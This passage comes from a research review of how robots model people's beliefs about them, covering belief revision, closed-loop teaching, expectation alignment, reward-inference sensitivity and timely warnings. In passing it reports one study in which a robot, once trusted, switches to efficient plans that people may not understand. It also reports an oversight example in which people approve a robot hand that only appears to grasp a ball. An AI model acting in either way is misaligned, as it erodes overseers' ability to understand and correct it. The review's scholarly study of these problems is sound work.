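People often change more than that. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave participants everyday statements that conflicted with a new fact. For example, the statements might be that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, and the new fact that this person can concentrate. Participants could resolve the conflict by giving up either the belief that the person is worried or the general rule. In two experiments, with 62 and 60 people, 83% and 86% of the classifiable answers changed a rule.

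The researchers count this as a bigger change than necessary because a rule covers many cases. In their third experiment, with another 60 people, they tested this more directly by replacing each rule with several specific statements. In the two simpler kinds of problem, one change was enough to remove the conflict, but participants made 2.14 and 2.87 changes on average. In the hardest kind, at most two changes were necessary, and participants made 3.81 on average.

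None of these statements were about robots, but the same habit would cause trouble for model reconciliation. If a robot explains that it can't lift one box, it adds one fact to its estimate of M^R_h, but the person may conclude that it can't lift boxes. The robot's next plan, to lift a different box, will then puzzle the person, even though according to the robot's estimate, it needs no explanation. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) proposes a framework that would let a system's model of the person change in this broader way.

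There is less evidence about disbelief. Vasileiou and colleagues told participants in their second experiment that the explanations came from a trustworthy source, so the results don't show how people treat an explanation they doubt. Persona's ratings allow for doubt, but neither planner does.

### Testing what people have learned

A robot can check the result of an update rule instead of relying on the rule entirely. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a delivery robot that teaches people how it weighs mud against distance. The robot treats crossing mud as being as bad as three extra moves. It first takes a two-move detour around mud, which implies that mud is at least as bad as two moves. It then drives through mud when the detour would take four moves, which implies that mud is no worse than four.

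The program tracks the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about the weights the learner attributes to the robot. After each demonstration, the program keeps its confidence in the guesses that fit and lowers its confidence in the others, with larger reductions for worse fits. The learner then has to predict the robot's route in a new situation. If the prediction is wrong, the lesson did not have the effect the program assumed, so the program corrects its estimate and gives another demonstration and test.

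The experiment compared three groups of 68 people. Their error was measured as how much worse their predicted routes were than the robot's real ones. It averaged 0.42 for people who saw only demonstrations, 0.29 for those who also had tests and feedback, and 0.24 for those taught with the full method, which gave extra lessons after mistakes. The full method cut the error by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so most of the benefit may come from testing people, and less from tailoring extra lessons to each person's beliefs. The results also don't show how closely the particle filter matched those beliefs.

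Lee and colleagues added tests partly because, in their earlier work, carefully chosen demonstrations had improved people's understanding of later lessons but worsened their understanding of the first ones. A robot that assumed people had learned every lesson would have overestimated what they knew.

The particle filter also assumes that people learn by working out the robot's rewards and costs. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) provides some evidence on this from the same lessons. Of 25 participants who had to explain their predictions, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs. The others mostly restated the goal, copied earlier demonstrations or described how confused or confident they were. The assumption therefore fits the majority, but a tracker that applied it to everyone would model many learners incorrectly.

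Another option is to learn the update rule from data. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian and Tomizuka, 2023) fits a model of how people's beliefs about a robot's properties, such as its inertia, change with experience. The robot can then choose actions that help people learn faster. To make the computation manageable, Tian and Tomizuka had to restrict how complex those beliefs could be.

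### Evidence from more than one session

Very little of this evidence extends beyond a single session. The human studies of active explicable planning, Persona and closed-loop teaching each tested beliefs within one session. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) found that most work in the area dealt with one-off interactions or updates in only one direction, and called for studies of longer collaborations across several tasks.

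Narayan tested people again 24 to 36 hours after teaching them about the robot. Thirty of the 39 participants returned. People who had only practised predicting the robot's routes did slightly worse than on the first day, while those who had also explained their reasoning or corrected mistaken routes did slightly better. None of the differences between groups were significant, but each group had only 8 to 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The results show no clear sign of rapid forgetting, but the study did not measure what people remember after a month.

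Some longer studies measure general attitudes. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people taught a robot to recognise objects over five sessions. Their trust fell if the robot forgot earlier objects and stayed about the same if it remembered them. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), the robot behaves as people expect at first and, once they trust it, switches to more efficient plans that they may not understand. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people rated every chatbot version tested as more competent and useful with each session. None of these ratings show which beliefs had changed.

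*Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, by Rueben, Klow and colleagues, is a long-term study of how people formed ideas about a robot's senses, its rules of behaviour and its communication with others. The study was qualitative and meant to generate hypotheses, so it doesn't provide rates of change that a planner could use.

In *Dynamics of Mental Models* (2025), Gebellí, Garell and colleagues came closest to measuring how people's beliefs about a robot change. They followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a hospital for five weeks while a robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts to their phones, for instance when it detected someone on the floor. Staff answered the same questions before and after a tutorial and then every week, and rated how sure they were of each answer. The questions included what the robot does after it finds a door closed that should be open, and how it detects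 that a patient is standing.

On topics where staff had too little information, their answers became more confident but no more accurate as they spent more time with the robot. Gebellí and colleagues think that wrong beliefs persisted because the robot gave little feedback to correct them. Someone who sees the robot raise an alert about a standing patient can't tell whether it measured body heat or shoulder height. In a Bayesian update, an observation that fits every candidate model equally well should leave a person no surer which is right. The staff became surer anyway, so a robot that used such an update to track their beliefs would have underestimated how firmly they held the mistaken ones.

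## What goes wrong when the model is wrong

When a robot plans with a wrong estimate of what hospital staff believe about it, the consequences depend on how it uses that estimate.

Suppose a robot can reach a storeroom by route A in 10 minutes or by route B in 12. Both routes are open and a nurse knows this, but the robot wrongly thinks the nurse believes A is blocked. An explicable planner takes B, which adds 2 minutes and causes the surprise it was meant to avoid. A planner that explains itself takes A and tells the nurse that A is open, which the nurse already knew.

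Now suppose the robot is right about A and B, but the nurse also believes the robot could use route C at a cost of 8. In fact, C is too narrow for the robot. If the robot's estimate leaves out this belief, A looks like the route the nurse expects, so either planner takes A without comment. The nurse then thinks the robot took a route that cost 2 more than necessary.

The robot may also know about the mistaken belief about C and still fail to correct it. It might report that C "falls within the costmap's inflation radius", meaning that its map adds a safety margin around walls and the margins close the gap. This is correct, but a nurse who thinks in terms of doors and corridors won't understand it. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues treat a shared vocabulary as a requirement for any explanation.

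| Failure | What the nurse believes | What the robot thinks the nurse believes | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless cost | A and B are open | A is blocked | Takes B |
| Needless explanation | A and B are open | A is blocked | Takes A and says that A is open |
| Missing explanation | C is open and costs 8 | A is the cheapest route | Takes A in silence |
| Unfamiliar concepts | C is open and costs 8 | C is open and costs 8 | Takes A and talks about the costmap |

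### What the robot can notice

The robot needs evidence from the nurse to detect any of these failures, because it checks its plan against the same estimate that is wrong.

When the robot takes B, it expects no reaction, so a question or a sign of surprise would count against its estimate. But the nurse may instead conclude that A is blocked. The robot's false estimate then becomes true, and the robot has a reason to take B on every later trip.

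A needless explanation is even harder to detect. Once the robot has said that A is open, it assumes the nurse believes this, and the nurse does. Only a reply such as "I know" would reveal the mistake. One needless explanation does little harm, but many add up. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), people who had already received fuller explanations of a robot's failures responded better to brief ones, which also saved time. Zakershahrak and colleagues mention that a needless explanation can help by prompting the person to report an error in M^R. For example, a nurse who hears that A is open might reply that it flooded an hour ago.

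If the robot says nothing about C, it can learn of the problem only when the nurse asks, steps in or looks puzzled. Even then, it won't know that C is the reason, and it may respond with facts about A and B.

The nurse may nod at the remark about the costmap without understanding it. The robot will then record the fact as learned and expect no confusion next time. It could check whether the nurse understood by asking them to predict its next route, as the delivery robot did with its learners.

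### A missing experiment

Researchers could measure these failures by deliberately giving a planner a wrong mental model. In the rescue-map study, for example, the robot could have planned its explanations for a different map from the one on the participant's screen. No published experiment seems to have tested an explicable or explaining planner this way with human participants.

One reason is that the planners take the human mental model as an input. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) defends this on the grounds that developers usually have a generic model of the user when they release a product. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan and colleagues leave uncertainty about the mental model to later work. The simulations by Soni and colleagues come closest to testing a wrong model. In them, a robot that used one labelling model for everybody did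 much worse than one that inferred each user's type. But the users were simulated, so they couldn't conclude that A must be blocked or nod without understanding.

The planned experiment on two-way reconciliation in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would compare cases where the robot, the person, both or neither lack some facts. It would count the edits needed to turn the person's final model into the true one. But the only errors in the starting models are missing facts, so nobody in the experiment would hold a false belief like the one about C.

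### Rewards for a world that doesn't exist

A person's false beliefs can also affect what they tell the robot to do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies people who write a reward function for a robot while mistaken about its world. The person picks a reward by imagining, in M^R_h, how the robot would act to maximise it, but the robot maximises it in M^R.

What the person really wants is for the robot to reach some states and stay out of others. Mechergui and Sreedharan express this as limits on how often the robot visits each state, with later visits counting for less. "Reach the storeroom" means a frequency above 0, and "keep out of the operating theatre" means a frequency of exactly 0. They then define two properties of a reward:

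- It is **human-sufficient** if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all their expectations in M^R_h.
- It is **misspecified** if at least one policy that is optimal for it in M^R breaks at least one of those expectations.

The paper's main theorem is that sometimes every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. In its example, a robot can press one of two switches. The right switch leads to a safe end state and the left to an unsafe one, but the person believes the reverse. They will accept only a reward that makes pressing left better than pressing right, and any such reward sends the real robot to the unsafe state. A reward that makes the robot press right would work, but the person would reject it.

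The example depends on the person rewarding the press of a switch. If the person could instead reward the end state, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the robot would press the right-hand switch in M^R, the person would imagine it pressing the left one, and the reward would be correct in both models. The theorem still holds in other cases, for instance if what the person wants is impossible in M^R. But the example suggests that rewarding results is safer than rewarding the steps towards them.

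That advice has limits in practice. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people often build a strategy into a reward and may ignore states they think the robot can't reach. A nurse who believes the robot can't open the theatre door has no reason to penalise it for going in.

### Recovering what the person wanted

Inverse reward design, an earlier method, treats the stated reward as evidence of a true reward that the person had in mind. If no single reward is right in both models, that search can fail. Mechergui and Sreedharan look for the person's expectations instead, since these carry over from one model to the other. They assume that the robot knows M^R_h and that the person can work out the optimal policies in it. The robot then takes four steps:

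1. It marks a state as possibly forbidden if no optimal policy in M^R_h visits it. If an optimal policy did visit a forbidden state, the person would not have accepted the reward.
2. It marks a state as possibly required if every optimal policy in M^R_h visits it.
3. It looks for a policy in M^R that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one. If there is one, it follows it.
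4. Otherwise, it finds which of these conditions are in conflict, asks the person about some of those states, and returns to step 3 with the answers.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a) with which the robot takes action a in state s. For every state, they must satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s),

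where start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The left side is how often the robot is in s, and the right side is how often it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. To find out whether an optimal policy can avoid a state, the program sets that state's frequency to 0 and checks whether the robot can still earn the highest possible reward. (The program printed for step 3 requires only that the robot visit required states with a frequency of at least 0, which every policy does. It needs a small positive minimum instead.)

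Suppose the nurse rewards the robot for reaching the storeroom and thinks A is open, but this time A is blocked. Every optimal policy in M^R_h goes through A, so A is possibly required and B is possibly forbidden. In M^R, the robot can only take B, so it asks whether it has to go through A and whether it has to avoid B. If B passes through the operating theatre, the robot finds out before it goes in.

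Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid problem, with five random versions of each at four sizes. The table shows averages for the largest grids. For comparison, it includes the expectations that a modified form of inverse reward design violated.

| Problem | Grid | Questions asked | Time | Violations by inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movable walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 seconds | 3.6 |
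| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 seconds | 6 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 seconds | 1 |
| Puddles | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 seconds | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 seconds | 1.42 |

The new method is guaranteed not to violate any expectations. Another method that asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Fourteen questions is a lot for one errand, but far fewer than asking about each of the 121 cells.

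The inverse reward design program received the same lists of possibly forbidden and required states but could not ask questions, so the violations mainly show the value of asking. Comparing the method with a program that asked about states at random would have better tested whether it chooses good questions. The answers also came from a program that looked up the truth, whereas a nurse might misunderstand a question about a single grid cell.

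The guarantee also depends on the robot's estimate of M^R_h. The method is designed for people who are wrong about the robot, but it can fail silently when this estimate is wrong. Suppose the estimate wrongly gives B a cost of 10 for the nurse, the same as A. Both routes are then optimal in the estimated model, so the program marks B as allowed, on the basis that the nurse would have accepted either. With A blocked, the robot drives through the operating theatre without asking.

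### How far a small error can spread

Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning M^R_h with the methods of Reddy and colleagues or Gong and Zhang. A learned model will always be slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors have small effects. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines this question for programs that infer people's goals from their actions. Such a program needs a model of how people act on their goals, including what they believe about how the machine works.

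Their negative result is that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers give the most reward if the person's reward parameter is near 0, and high numbers do if it is near 1. A robot using an ordinary model would therefore infer a high parameter from a pick of 0.9. But people with a parameter below 0.001 might have a fondness for numbers extremely close to 0.9 that makes them a billion times as likely to pick one. If the range of favoured numbers is narrow enough, these people still behave almost exactly as the ordinary model predicts, but a pick of 0.9 is now evidence of a parameter near 0.

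Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the action the program observed. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a positive result for human models that are strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as the reward for an option rises, it can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the average difference between the real and assumed behaviour, so halving that difference halves the limit. Here c measures how strongly the condition holds.

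For false beliefs about how a machine moves, they show that the difference in behaviour is at most

2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest error in the believed transition probabilities. This limit can be very loose. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, it equals 800Δ, and with γ = 0.99 it equals 80,000Δ. An improvement in the model always lowers the limit, but the limit may still be too high to rule out a serious mistake.

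Their experiments were more reassuring. In one, 10 people played *Lunar Lander*, and a program learned to imitate their combined play. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A second program had to infer the position of the landing pad from this behaviour. Its error shrank steadily as its model of the pilot was changed from a nearly perfect player to the imitation of the real ones. However, the program had only one number to infer, and pooling the players hid any differences between them.

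Choosing the wrong kind of model can do more harm than the human error it ignores. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared programs given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with programs that always assumed the person was roughly rational. The wrong assumption reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A program that assumes they can see both infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Gong and Zhang's coffee study found a similar effect with real participants, where ignoring a false belief reversed the inferred preference.

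Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that the positive result is less reassuring than it appears. They object that its condition is hard to interpret and that it assumes only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because two rewards can be far apart and lead to the same behaviour, as with 1 and 100 for reaching the storeroom, or close together and lead to opposite behaviour, as with 0.01 and −0.01. They instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. With that measure, they conclude that very mild errors in the human model can still lead to very large errors in the reward.

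The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate call a model robust only if the error stays small for every reward under consideration, so one bad case disqualifies it. Hong and colleagues tried a few plausible biases and found no bad cases. A robot's designer can reasonably expect a better human model to help on average, but can't use a model's overall accuracy to rule out a large mistake about a particular person. Neither paper tested explicable planning or model reconciliation, where a small error can abruptly change the outcome when two plans have similar costs, as with A and B.

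### Allowing for error

A robot can reduce the damage by planning with probabilities instead of a single guess. In the earlier case where A and B are both open, let q be the probability that the nurse thinks A is blocked. Suppose the penalty is 5 for puzzling the nurse and 1 for sending a message.

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Takes A in silence | 10 + 5q |
| Takes A and says that it is open | 11 |
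| Takes B in silence | 12 + 5(1 − q) |

A needless message carries a penalty of 1, a missing one 5, and a needless detour 7. With these penalties, speaking is better than silence once q is above 0.2, and B is never worth taking. When the penalty for a message is this small, a robot that is unsure should usually explain. It could also use an explanation that works in every model on a list. Neither approach helps with C if nobody has thought of it.

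*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes a way to avoid specifying people's beliefs exactly. In its example, people trained a simulated robot hand by watching videos, and some approved because they thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A program that accounted for this mistake could treat their approval as approval of grasping. The paper shows that the program doesn't need the exact belief model and can use a broader one that "covers" it, meaning one that can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the exact model allows. The broader model must still be specific enough for the feedback to determine the person's values. The paper suggests building such models from large pretrained AI models, but it contains only theory and small worked examples.

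### Catching a misunderstanding in time

Another approach is to watch what a person does and step in when a false belief is about to cause trouble. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) describes an assistant that watches someone in a kitchen. The person wants to turn on either of two ovens and doesn't know there is oil on the floor in front of the right-hand one. A one-way door leads to that side of the room.

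The assistant knows what the person believes about the kitchen but not which oven they have chosen. It builds a planning model with two copies of every fact, one for what the person believes and one for what is true. If an action would work in the person's version but not in the true one, the model sets a "plan failed" marker. The assistant then uses the steps it has seen to estimate how likely it is that the person is following a plan that sets the marker. It assumes a plan's probability is proportional to e^(−cost). If only two plans were left, one of 7 steps that would fail and one of 8 steps that would work, the failing plan would have a probability of 73%.

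The assistant decides what to say by searching over possible versions of the person's model for the smallest correction that rules out every plan that would fail. The search for a minimally complete explanation is similar, but that explanation only has to make one plan optimal.

The assistant also warns too late if it waits until failure is more likely than success, because the person has already gone through the one-way door. A warning then keeps them out of the oil but leaves them unable to reach either oven. Caglar therefore has the assistant estimate the cost of waiting one more step. It multiplies the probability that the person's plan is doomed by the average cost of the possible next states. A state has the cost of failure if the goal has become unreachable, and the cost of a warning otherwise. Suppose a warning costs 1, failure costs 2, and the probability of a doomed plan is 60%.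 If someone following such a plan has a 50% chance of going through the door next, waiting costs 0.6 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9. That is less than the cost of a warning, so the assistant stays silent. If the probability of a doomed plan is 80%, waiting costs 1.2, so the assistant speaks.

Caglar tested both rules in four standard planning domains, with 25 pairs of true and human models in each. The human models were copies of the true ones with five random deletions.

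| Domain | Average step at which the plan would fail | Failures missed by waiting until failure is likelier | Average step at which the cost-based rule warns | Time for the cost-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 4.04 | 3.6 in 5 | 0.95 | 77 seconds |
| Rovers | 7.04 | 4.8 in 5 | 2.9 | 1,801 seconds |
| Gripper | 3.44 | 4.8 in 5 | 1.2 | 154 seconds |
| Zenotravel | 4.16 | 4.2 in 5 | 0.5 | 1,553 seconds |

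The cost-based rule never missed a failure. But every test plan seems to have been one that would have ended in failure, so an assistant that always gave its warning at the start would have done just as well. In Zenotravel, the rule nearly always warned at the start. Caglar warns that needless messages burden people and may lead them to ignore later ones, but these tests couldn't measure false alarms. In two of the domains, the program also took more than 25 minutes, which is too slow to warn someone in a real kitchen before they reach the oil.

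There is some evidence that correcting such beliefs works. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) presents a system that corrects false beliefs about whether a plan will work, either by telling the person something or by acting in the environment. In a user study, the system resolved misconceptions that participants held.

Caglar's kitchen assistant looks for false beliefs about the task, which belong to M^H. The same search could cover beliefs about the robot if the person's plan depended on the robot. If the nurse goes to wait at the far end of C, for example, the robot could predict that the handover will fail and mention that C is too narrow. But the assistant can only predict which plans will fail if it knows the person's model. If the robot's estimate leaves out the nurse's belief that the robot can use C, the search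 won't find a plan that uses C, and the robot will have no reason to warn the nurse.
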